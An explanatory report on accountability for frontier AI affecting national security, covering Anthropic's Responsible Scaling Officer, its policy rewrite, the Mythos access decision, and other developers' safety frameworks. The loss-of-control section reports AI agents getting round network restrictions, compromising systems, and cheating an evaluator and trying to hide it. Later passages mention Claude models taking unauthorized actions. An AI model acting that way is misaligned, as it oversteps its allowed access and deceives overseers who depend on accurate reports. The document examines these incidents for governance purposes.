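# Accountability for frontier AI that affects national security, from company roles to public oversight

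## What accountability for a frontier model requires

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A small number of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models and make most of the decisions about them, such as how to test them, when to release them and who may use them. These are more than ordinary commercial decisions because some of the models now have national security capabilities, meaning abilities that could materially help or harm a state, such as advanced cyberattack, weapons development or uncontrolled autonomous action. Accountability here means that the people who make these decisions have to explain them to someone who can judge the explanation and act on it.

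### One company's decision

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model found nearly all of them without human steering and also worked out ways to exploit many of them. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes one flaw that had been in OpenBSD for 27 years, though that operating system has a reputation for security and runs many firewalls. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

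Anthropic then had to decide who could use the model. It kept the model off general release and gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By October it had set up three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for.

This may well have been a good decision. But a hospital that ran the same flawed software and was not on the list carried part of the risk. An attacker might get hold of the model if the list was too long, and the hospital's flaws might go unfixed if it was too short. Nobody owed the hospital an explanation. Anthropic did talk to US officials, and it wrote that an independent third-party body might be ideal for running such work in the medium term. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 has since given the US government a part in choosing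 early users, but the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* that the order contains no criteria for the choice.

### The capabilities, and who bears the harm

Governments worry most about four kinds of danger. The Mythos case involves one of them, cyber capability. The same skill can help a defender patch a flaw or an attacker exploit it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. It left open whether attackers or defenders would gain more.

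The worry about chemical and biological weapons is that a model could give a novice expert-level help. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule this out. The tests had not shown that the models were dangerous either, so someone had to judge how much doubt was tolerable.

Loss of control means AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the ability to operate this way, but that judgement now looks dated. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, between May and July, AI agents in internal evaluations at OpenAI got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People regained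 control, so the episode did not meet the definition, but it came uncomfortably close.

Theft of the model matters because it puts the other dangers beyond the developer's control. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and whoever copies them can run the model elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues write that when a developer publishes weights, nobody can recall them, users can strip out the safeguards more easily, and misuse becomes harder to trace. Much the same would hold for stolen weights.

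If a frontier model goes wrong, its developer loses money and reputation, but most of the damage falls on people who never dealt with the company, often in other countries. Economists call this an externality, and competition makes it worse, since a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that does not. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, in which they saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. If governments and companies carried on as before, the panel gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That figure averages opinions, so it is less precise than the decimal suggests. The more useful finding for accountability is that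 the panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, but gave developers and governance bodies the most responsibility for acting. It also ranked national security among the three most exposed sectors.

### What the word means

People often use "accountable" as a compliment. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Mark Bovens distinguishes accountability in this sense, as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which somebody can call an actor to account. A company can have the virtue without the mechanism. For example, it may publish long, candid reports on its models because its leaders believe in doing so, and stop when they change their minds.

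Accountability here means a mechanism, and the usual definition comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It describes a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is whoever receives the account, such as a minister, a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. *LAAF* (2026), which adapts this scheme to AI applications, lists the standards for judging conduct as a separate element. That element is weak for frontier models. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

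The definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes publishing test results, which gives a forum information but does not create one, and consulting the public, which lets people speak before a decision but obliges nobody to justify it afterwards. Bovens includes consequences in the definition, although some scholars require only explanation and debate. His reason is that the possibility of a sanction, even an unused one, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. The forum need not impose the sanction itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failure and leave parliament to act.

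*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) examines an argument from Hoffman and Beato that in effect makes customers the forum. Hoffman and Beato want developers to be free to release AI without asking permission. Customers who dislike how a product works, or how little they know about it, can refuse to deal with the developer. This is a reasonable answer when the customer is the one harmed, but people who lose power when an attacker shuts down a grid may never have bought anything from the company whose model helped the attacker.

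Accountability is easily confused with responsibility, legal liability and authority. Responsibility for a task means that it is someone's job, and an engineer can be responsible for the cyber tests without having to justify the release. *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, by the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2014), defines responsibility as contributing to an outcome and accountability as having to answer for it or face sanctions. Legal liability is exposure to a penalty or a claim for damages. It can supply the consequences, and courts are among Bovens's forums, but victims can ordinarily claim damages only after the harm has happened, and they must trace it to its source. Bengio and colleagues doubt that tracing it will be easy, because developers, application builders, deployers and users are all involved. Authority is the power to decide, and a person can have a great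 deal of it without answering to anyone.

The definition seems a poor fit for frontier models in one respect, because accounts come after the fact, when it is too late to prevent a catastrophe. Bovens partly answers this by noting that people who expect questions behave differently in advance, and that a parliamentary committee can make ministers justify a position before they negotiate. A forum can likewise examine the decision to release a model, or to give it to fifty organisations, before anything has gone wrong, because that decision is itself conduct.

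### The problem of many hands

Many people probably helped decide that Mythos Preview should go to those organisations, including the researchers who trained it, the staff who tested it, security engineers, lawyers and executives. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. When many people contribute to a result in many ways, it becomes hard to say that any one of them is responsible for it. Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*.

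Bovens describes four ways for a forum to cope:

- It can hold the organisation as a whole to account, which saves it the detective work.
- It can go to the person at the top, who answers for everyone below.
- It can pick any member and hold that person to account for everything, which is rarely fair outside small bodies such as cabinets.
- It can judge each individual by what that individual did, which is the fairest course and demands the most inside knowledge.

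Thompson objects to the first two. Individuals still suffer when an organisation is punished, and if only the organisation is responsible, then its members are all equally to blame or all excused. A leader who publicly "takes responsibility" typically suffers little, and people often stop looking into what happened.

The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 shows the drawback of avoiding names altogether. In its 567-page report, the commission blamed a "failure of imagination", among other things, but chose not to blame individuals, partly to keep its bipartisan membership from breaking apart. Thompson objects on practical grounds that a reader who wants to redesign the offices that failed cannot learn from the report who failed to share information, or what else that person could have done.

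Thompson proposes appointing specific people in advance to oversee how an organisation works, and giving them the independence and information they need. If they neglect that job, they can be held responsible for the neglect, even when many people contributed to the disaster. Thompson admits the irony that this adds to the number of people involved. It also narrows what the named person answers for, from a cyberattack across a continent, which no individual can answer for, to whether the company finished its cyber tests before it gave out access.

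### Five tests

Thompson holds people responsible for an outcome insofar as they helped cause it, by act or omission, and acted neither in ignorance nor under compulsion. Someone called before a forum therefore has three good excuses: they could not have stopped it, they did not know, or they had no real choice. A sound accountability arrangement removes these excuses beforehand, so it can be tested on whether it removes each one. Bovens's definition of accountability adds two more tests, whether there are consequences and whether the forum has some claim to judge.

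*Authority to stop* deals with the first excuse. In Bovens's account, actors explain their own conduct, so a person who could only advise can truthfully reply that the conduct was someone else's. An arrangement meets this requirement if an identifiable person can halt training, release or continued access without anyone's agreement, and if whoever overrules that person does so on the record. Rosenbacke and colleagues add that someone should have used the stop, or tested it with independent observers present. Until then, no one has shown that it works. The power also has to apply before a model's weights are public, because no one can stop the model after that.

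Accountability requires *knowledge of the facts* on both sides, because one has a duty to explain and the forum has a right to ask questions. Developers know what went into training, what problems arose and how the model did in internal tests, while outsiders often know none of this. But developers' knowledge is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably predict behaviour in use, and that models increasingly distinguish between the two. The person who decides and the forum that judges must therefore be able to see the underlying evidence, including failed tests and known gaps, in time to act on it, but they cannot be required to have certainty. Understanding the evidence in time can be difficult. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but grasped its wider significance only after an audit in July.

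The third excuse is compulsion, and the corresponding test is *independence from pressure*. An arrangement passes if the people who want a particular answer cannot appoint, pay, promote or dismiss the person who gives it. The test also applies to the forum, because its judgement is worth little if the actor can punish it. Pressure may come from a chief executive, investors or a rival about to release something similar. It may also come from a government, which can depend on the companies it regulates for its own operations. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest asking who can fire a supervisor and who pays their pension. They note that NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, to check software that could endanger astronauts.

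*Real consequences for failure* come from the last clause of the definition. An arrangement meets this requirement only if it settles in advance what will happen, to whom, and who can make it happen, and if the people concerned expect it. Formal powers are not enough. Switzerland's financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns for years, but never used the strongest of them before the bank collapsed in 2023. Some powers cover only part of a company's conduct. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, can make binding decisions in individual cases, but its wider recommendations are not binding, as one of its founding members explains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026).

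Consequences can also encourage the wrong behavior. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a surgeon can keep the death rate down by refusing sick patients, and they propose that reviewers judge a decision by what people knew at the time. Catastrophic risks give another reason to judge decisions this way. No fine can make up for a million deaths, so the penalty has to apply when someone skips a test or ignores a warning, whether or not harm follows.

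*Standing to decide for those affected* is the least familiar test. Bovens wrote about public bodies, where voters delegate power to a parliament, parliament to ministers and ministers to officials, and each answers to whoever delegated to them. His democratic yardstick is whether bodies with a democratic mandate can monitor conduct and get it changed. A private developer is outside this chain. Voters did not delegate to Anthropic the choice of who should have a tool for finding flaws in everyone's software, and no amount of expertise gives the company that mandate. An arrangement passes if the people exposed to the risk can trace the final decision to someone they can vote out, challenge in court or reach through their representatives. No arrangement fully passes across borders, since a decision under American law may have good standing for Americans but none for a Brazilian hospital that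 it affects.

The last test can conflict with the third. Shielding a regulator from elected politicians protects its judgement but weakens its link to voters. Bovens notes a similar tension over judges who strike down laws. No single person has to meet every test. An officer who has the facts but no power and an agency that has power and a way to get the facts may do better together than either would alone.

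### The arrangements to judge

Seven arrangements could provide some of what the tests require. One is a role inside the company, which Anthropic already has in its Responsible Scaling Officer, who carries out its published policy on catastrophic risk. In most of the others, whoever receives the account must also answer to someone else, so the table shows both steps.

| Arrangement | Who gives the account | Who receives it | To whom the receiver answers |
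|---|---|---|---|
| Company role: a named person inside the developer | The holder of the role | The chief executive or the board | Shareholders, and any other body with a part in choosing the board |
| Legal duty: an obligation fixed in statute | The company, or an individual the law names | A regulator or a court | The legislature, for a regulator; higher courts, for a court |
| Outside examiner: an evaluator or auditor from outside the company | The company | The examiner | Whoever appoints the examiner, under a contract or a law |
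| Government review: official testing before release | The company | The testing agency | Ministers or the president, and the legislature |
| Emergency order: an instruction to restrict or withdraw a model | The company | The department that issues the order | The head of government, the legislature and the courts |
| Licence: legal permission to train, release or export a model | The applicant, later the licence holder | The licensing authority | The legislature, and courts that hear appeals |
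| Oversight body: a public institution with a legal mandate over developers | The developers | The body | The legislature, the courts and the public |

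## Setting up an accountable role inside a company

A company can create an accountable role without a law requiring it. In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI. The RSP is a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks from its models. Most other large developers have one too, but they tend to give the decisions to a committee or to unnamed executives, so Anthropic's role is the best one to study in detail.

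### What the Responsible Scaling Officer does

The current text is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It gives the RSO six duties:

- propose changes to the policy when it needs them
- approve relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on the risk assessments
- check major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, against the policy
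- oversee how the company carries out the policy, including whether the work has enough resources
- receive and deal with reports that someone may have broken the policy
- decide what the policy means where its wording leaves room for judgement

These duties give one member of staff a lot of power, and some of them can conflict. Suppose an engineer thinks the company skipped a required test before a release. The engineer's complaint could go to the same RSO who decided that the policy did not require the test and approved the release on that basis. Anthropic has partly addressed this by opening other channels for complaints, but the same person still interprets the rules and approves decisions under them.

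In October 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Kaplan took over from Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, who was then chief technology officer. Both held the job while also holding a senior post in the company whose decisions they were checking. The policy does not name the holder or require the company to announce a change, so outsiders find out only if Anthropic tells them.

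### From a draft risk report to a decision

Every three to six months Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its deployed models and on some models that it uses only internally. The report has to cover the threats, the test results and the safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic sets out the procedure in four steps:

1. The company's own specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
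2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. The company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The report goes to the chief executive and the RSO, together with the internal criticism and any outside comments. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough, and they also decide on any development or deployment plans that follow from it.
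4. After approving the report, they promptly send it to the Board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), with their decisions and the internal criticism.

The last step is useful even though the Board and the trust hear about the decision afterwards. They also get the objections, so a director can see what the specialists' critics said and ask why the chief executive and the RSO went ahead anyway. At least 200 employees also see the full report. Until July every employee with regular clearance was entitled to it, but Anthropic narrowed access because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

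The Board and the trust have to approve the report themselves only when a decision to go ahead depends heavily on a comparison with other developers. For example, a model might give real help to someone making a biological weapon, while a rival already sells a model that gives about as much. Anthropic could then argue that its own release adds little to the danger. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy allowed such arguments, and they need a second look because every developer can make them about the others. But the policy does not specify who decides whether a comparison has played a "major role". The chief executive and the RSO will probably decide first, since the report reaches them first.

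The policy seems to require approval from both the chief executive and the RSO, which would give the RSO a veto. However, it has no rule for what happens if they disagree, sets no fixed term for the RSO, and doesn't specify who appoints or dismisses the RSO. If the chief executive can replace the RSO, the chief executive can get around the veto.

Timing also leaves a gap, because Risk Reports do not come out with each new model and a release can fall between two of them. If a newly released model is significantly more capable than anything the company has analysed publicly, Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it deploys the model. If a model used only internally poses significantly greater risks, Anthropic must publish the analysis within 30 days of reaching that conclusion. The four steps apply to Risk Reports, but the policy does not repeat them for these separate analyses.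 The main check on a release between reports is therefore the RSO's general duty to approve relevant decisions.

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This is good evidence that the company will accept some commercial cost, but weak evidence about the RSO's power, because the chief executive wanted the pause. A better test would be a case where the RSO refused a release that the chief executive wanted.

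### The Board and the trust behind the role

If the RSO and the chief executive approve something they should not have, the Board is responsible for correcting it, followed by the LTBT if the Board fails to. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with experience in fields such as AI safety and national security, under arrangements meant to keep them free of any financial interest in the company. Their main power is over who sits on the Board. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. It also has some say over external review of Risk Reports. But it has no general power to cancel a release, so trustees who object to one have to work through the directors they chose.

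That route has been weaker in practice than on paper. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, examines the company's charter as it stood in early October. The Board had seven seats and the trust filled four of them, but one of the four had been empty since a director resigned in May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The charter lets the chief executive break a tie, except when the chief executive has a conflict of interest. So for several months the trust's directors could not have outvoted the chief executive and the other two directors on an ordinary decision.

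Kahn (2026) reported that the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs filled one of two vacancies in October on the trust that controls Anthropic's board. The other dated from August, when the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. That move was not necessarily improper, but if trustees can expect senior jobs at the company they oversee, keeping them free of a financial interest while they serve only partly addresses conflicts of interest.

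A supermajority of stockholders can also override the trust under some conditions, and the size of the majority needed grows over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2023), in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*). The share offering changes who those stockholders are. Anthropic plans to issue a single special share, carrying 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, to a company that its seven co-founders own. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Kaplan, the RSO, is one of the seven. His share in control of the company makes him hard to push out, which helps him do the job, but it also means he is hardly a disinterested check on the company.

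The Board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The RSP does not mention the committee and directs its reports and notices to the Board as a whole, although the committee would be an obvious place for an RSO to take a dispute with the chief executive.

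### Reporting a breach from inside

A Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) can only act on problems they know about, and the people most likely to notice a skipped test are the engineers who should have run it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 (version 2.2), staff reported possible breaches to the RSO. That works badly when the complaint is about the RSO's own decision.

Version 3.4 lets staff report anonymously or by name. At least one recipient must be an executive who does not report to the RSO, and if the complaint concerns the RSO's conduct, at least one must be a member of the Board. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, keep a record, correct any breach it confirms and protect the person who reported it. The company updates the Board every quarter on all reports, including those it found baseless, and promptly tells the Board about any confirmed breach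 that involves a material safety risk. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach. This is useful because people are often unsure and do not want to accuse a colleague.

The quarterly updates probably matter more than they seem to, because if the Board saw only confirmed breaches, whoever ran the investigations would also decide what the Board learned. A director who sees that all twelve complaints in a quarter were dismissed can at least ask why.

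In October 2024, reporting on its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed a set of breaches that it had found itself. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area the tests were not designed to provide the safety margin the policy required, and in another the company had replaced the tests named in the policy without updating the text. Anthropic judged that none of this had posed more than minimal risk to the safety of its models.

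Anthropic deserves credit for looking for its own lapses and publishing the results. But it also judged how serious they were, and in three of the four cases it responded partly by changing or clarifying the rule. For instance, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six. The reasons were sensible, since rushed tests are often bad. A board should still keep count of how often a breach leads to a looser rule, because a series of individually reasonable changes can make the whole policy easier to meet.

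### OpenAI's advisers and its safety committee

OpenAI spreads the work over more people. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, staff document what a model can do and how well the safeguards work. A Safety Advisory Group of senior employees reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a person they designate, makes the final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can look into the process and ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision.

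The head of preparedness leads the technical work behind this. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic for the post in February 2026. The framework does not make a release depend on this person's approval, although the title suggests a role close to an RSO's. The head of preparedness can warn and recommend, but the chief executive can go ahead regardless.

The Safety and Security Committee has more power, because it can require safeguards up to and including halting a release, even if the framework would allow the release. The committee belongs to the board of the non-profit now called the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under that non-profit. Such a company must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who obtained commitments on safety. The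 committee's chair, the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the non-profit's board but attends the company's board only as an observer.

OpenAI made its commitments to state officials, who can object if it abandons them, whereas Anthropic's Board can amend the RSP after consulting the trust. The committee's chair also has no other job at OpenAI. But a committee of outside directors depends on staff to tell it when something is wrong. OpenAI's own engineers were slow to understand their agents' unauthorised traffic this year, and the committee could hardly have understood it sooner.

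### The other developers

In the 2025 versions of their frameworks, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI did not give any single named person the job that Anthropic gives its RSO.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework relied on councils. A model that reached an early-warning threshold needed a response plan, which bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council would review and approve. Microsoft's framework of the same month came closer to an accountable role, because the executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates, made the final decision on deployment after receiving the assessments and a recommendation. Microsoft also placed the framework under its existing internal audit and board oversight, and few younger companies had equivalents to build on.

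Meta had a leadership team decide whether to approve a release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. In August 2025 xAI said it intended to appoint "risk owners" for areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and loss of control. This could work well, because a cyber specialist may understand cyber tests better than a general risk officer. But xAI's framework did not clearly give risk owners the power to stop a release.

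The table puts these arrangements side by side. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI describe the 2025 versions.

| Company and role | Who appoints and removes | Who can overrule | Power to stop a release alone | Other executive post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Officer | No rule in the RSP | The Board; no rule for a dispute with the chief executive | Apparently yes, because the chief executive and the RSO approve together | Yes, for Kaplan and McCandlish |
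| OpenAI: head of preparedness | Management | The chief executive or a delegate | No | None announced on appointment |
| OpenAI: chair of the Safety and Security Committee | The non-profit's board | Presumably the non-profit's board | No, but the committee can | No |
| Google DeepMind: safety councils | No rule in the framework | Presumably senior management | No individual power; a council can withhold approval | Not specified |
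| Microsoft: executive officers for AI governance | Ordinary company procedures | The chief executive and the board | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes, they are executives |
| Meta: leadership team | Ordinary company procedures | Presumably the chief executive | No individual power | Yes, its members are company leaders |
| xAI: risk owners | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

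The entries marked "not specified" or "no rule" are probably the most important. When a company has no written rule for appointing and dismissing these people, management decides by default, and the role is usually supposed to check management.

### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve companies' frameworks with practice in safety-critical industries. It used 65 criteria in four groups, covering how companies find risks, analyse them, reduce them and govern the whole process. The governance criteria include whether the company has an executive risk officer, a management committee for risk, a set procedure for deciding whether to go ahead, and a way to escalate problems.

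The twelve frameworks scored between 8% and 35%. A company that adopted the best practice found in any of them on every criterion would still score only 52%. Copying the highest-scoring company would therefore help most developers but leave them well short of the criteria the researchers took from other industries.

These scores measure what the companies wrote, so a company can gain points for a promise it later breaks and miss points for a good practice it never published. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria, and someone who doubts that methods from aviation or nuclear power suit AI would not accept 100% as the right target. The study predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, so its result for Anthropic does not describe version 3.4.

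Almost none of the companies had set a numerical limit on the risk they would tolerate or said what capability would make them pause development. Without such limits, a risk officer who wants to stop a release has no agreed standard to cite. The officer has to convince colleagues who have spent months building the model that it is too dangerous, and they can fairly reply that nobody ever defined "too dangerous". A clear threshold would make the officer's case much easier to argue. It would also make it easier to show later that the officer had approved a model that crossed it.

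### Keeping the risk-takers, the checkers and the auditors apart

Banks and other large companies often divide risk management into three lines. In an AI company, the first line is the research and product teams, who take the risks and manage them day to day. The second line sets the rules and checks the first, and a risk officer would normally belong here. The third line is internal audit, whose staff work for the company but report to the board. They examine whether the other two lines are doing their jobs.

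Jonas Schuett applied this model to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022). The main reason for separating the lines is that even honest people are bad at finding fault with their own decisions. If the person who approved a release also reviews whether the approval process works, they will tend to conclude that it does.

Anthropic's RSO has duties in both the first and second lines. Approving a release is close to a first-line decision, while checking compliance belongs to the second line, and a chief science officer who holds the role already has a first-line job. For the third line, Anthropic promises regular internal reviews, without assigning them to anyone, and a review by an outside party about once a year. The outside review checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether the results were good. It would probably have caught the tests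 that ran three days late in 2024, but it might well have missed the ones that used weak techniques, which were arguably the more serious problem.

*How Frontier AI Companies Could Implement an Internal Audit Function* (2025) examines what a proper third line would need. It compares options for what the auditors should cover, whether they should be employees or outsiders, how often they should audit, and how much sensitive information they should see.

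Auditors who look only at individual models may miss a failure in how the company makes decisions, such as a rule that staff routinely waive. Employees know the systems and can see secret material with less risk of a leak, but their careers depend on the company. Outsiders are more independent but take longer to learn how things work. For most developers, a small permanent team that brings in outside specialists for particular audits seems best. A yearly audit alone would be too slow for a company that releases several models a year, so the team would also need a way to start an audit when something changes, such as when a new model can work unsupervised for much longer than earlier ones.

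Internal audit has limits even when a company sets it up well. Auditors can tell the board that the cyber tests were poor, but they cannot make the board take the finding seriously. They usually review a decision only after it is made, so the company still needs someone who can block it beforehand.

### Choices for a board

A board setting up such a role should first decide what happens when the officer and the chief executive disagree. The simplest rule is that the release waits until both agree or the board decides. If the board lets the chief executive overrule the officer, it should require the chief executive to send the directors written reasons the same day, before the model is released. These rules add almost no burden when the two agree, which will be most of the time.

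Requiring a board committee's consent to dismiss the officer would protect an officer who makes an unpopular decision better than any general promise of independence would. The same committee should have to approve any cut to the officer's pay or budget, because a chief executive who cannot fire the officer can still take away the officer's staff.

It is harder to decide whether the officer should also hold another executive post. A co-founder who is also chief science officer understands the models, hears about problems early and can speak bluntly to the chief executive. A full-time risk officer hired from outside may have none of these advantages, and colleagues may stop inviting them to meetings. But the chief science officer also wants the research to succeed, and has to find time for two demanding jobs. A board should probably prefer a full-time officer, provided the officer has the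 right to attend the meetings that shape release decisions. If it chooses a senior scientist anyway, someone else should interpret the policy and handle complaints.

The board also has to choose which decisions need the officer's approval. If only public release requires it, the company will already have made most of the important decisions by the time the officer is involved. A dangerous model can do harm while only employees are using it, and giving fifty organisations early access is also a kind of release.

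Some roles look sound in the policy and do very little. A director can often find this out by asking for a few records:

- The date on which the officer approved each recent release, next to the date on which the company told its customers to expect it. If the customers usually heard first, the approval was a formality.
- Any release that the officer delayed or changed. A careful company might have none for a while, but after several years and dozens of models it should have some.
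- The criticism that staff wrote about the last risk report, and the replies. A file with no serious criticism suggests that nobody thought it worth the trouble.
- The name of the person who acts when the officer is ill or on holiday, and whether that person has ever been told.

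## Whether a company role can answer for risks to governments

If a board makes all of these choices well, its officer can answer to the directors for what the company does. A government needs to know whether the same officer can also answer for the risk that a model helps someone attack its power grid or military networks.

### What an insider can do that a government cannot

The main reason to want someone inside the company to answer for these risks is that they can act before outsiders know what a model can do. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026, weeks before it announced Mythos Preview. Few people outside the company knew what the model could do during those weeks, so few could have made decisions about it.

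An insider can also act quickly. After two incidents with its models came to light in late July, Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). The company moved teams to other work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning, Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). To order such a pause, a government agency would have needed evidence and legal authority, and would probably have had to give the company time to object.

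Interpreting test results often requires someone who knows the model well. Anthropic gave biology as an example in February. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. An outsider who saw only the scores could easily overestimate or underestimate the risk.

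A named officer also gives outsiders someone to question. A minister who asks a company why it released a model will probably get a statement from the press office. If the minister can ask the person who approved the release, it is much easier to find out what they knew at the time and to follow up on vague answers.

### Anthropic rewrites its own policy

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), from 2023, required a matching set of safeguards for each defined level of capability. If a model reached a level before its safeguards were in place, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment until they were. An officer who wanted to refuse a release could cite the policy's text.

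In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. According to GovAI, Anthropic replaced it with a list of protections it will keep whatever its rivals do and a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Security strong enough to stop a state from stealing a model's weights now appears only among the recommendations. Anthropic kept all its existing protections, so the promise it gave up was about stronger future models.

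Anthropic openly gave its reasons: the capability levels had turned out to be hard to recognise, governments had moved slowly, and it feared that some safeguards for stronger models "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Its example was the top security standard of RAND, a research institute, meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND had judged that nobody could meet this standard yet and that meeting it would probably take help from the national security community. Anthropic was in effect telling governments that it could not keep the risk low by itself.

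The old rules had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it might then have to add very costly safeguards or even pause.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second let it do so if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. So the promise to pause was always conditional, although many readers took it as binding. The GovAI researchers disliked the rewrite at first but warmed to it, because they preferred honesty about constraints to a promise the company would not keep. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher and saw "no commitments, only statements of intent".

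GovAI is probably right about honesty, but the change weakens the officer. Under the old policy, a director could ask whether the required safeguards were in place, and the answer was yes or no. Now the director often has to ask whether the company's explanation is good enough, a much easier test for the company to meet. Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, as it clarified in April, but it is hard to hold anyone to account for not pausing when pausing is optional.

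Holden Karnofsky led the work on the new version and defended it publicly in detail. Anthropic did not say in its announcement what the RSO had recommended or whether any director had objected.

The old policy listed cyber operations as a capability under active assessment. GovAI noticed that the new one didn't mention them, and guessed that Anthropic no longer thought them likely to cause a catastrophe. Yet Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models that same month, and six weeks later it was restricting access to one of them because of its cyber abilities. To its credit, the company took the danger seriously anyway, but the RSO's policy had no threshold for the capability that governments were about to worry about most.

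### Who got Claude Mythos

Anthropic limited Mythos-class models to selected partners working on cyber defence until June, when it had stronger cyber safeguards and made one generally available. Constantin reported that Amodei later estimated Anthropic had lost a significant part of its several-month lead by waiting. By October, Anthropic was saying that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay therefore gave defenders some months at best, and its value depends on how many flaws they fixed in that time.

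If the policy worked as written, the RSO approved this plan and checked the contracts with the partners. But it was Amodei who defended the decision in October, in a long post on X. He was replying to a list of criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer, including the delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepted that these decisions had been costly, but thought that other considerations had forced the company to make several of them.

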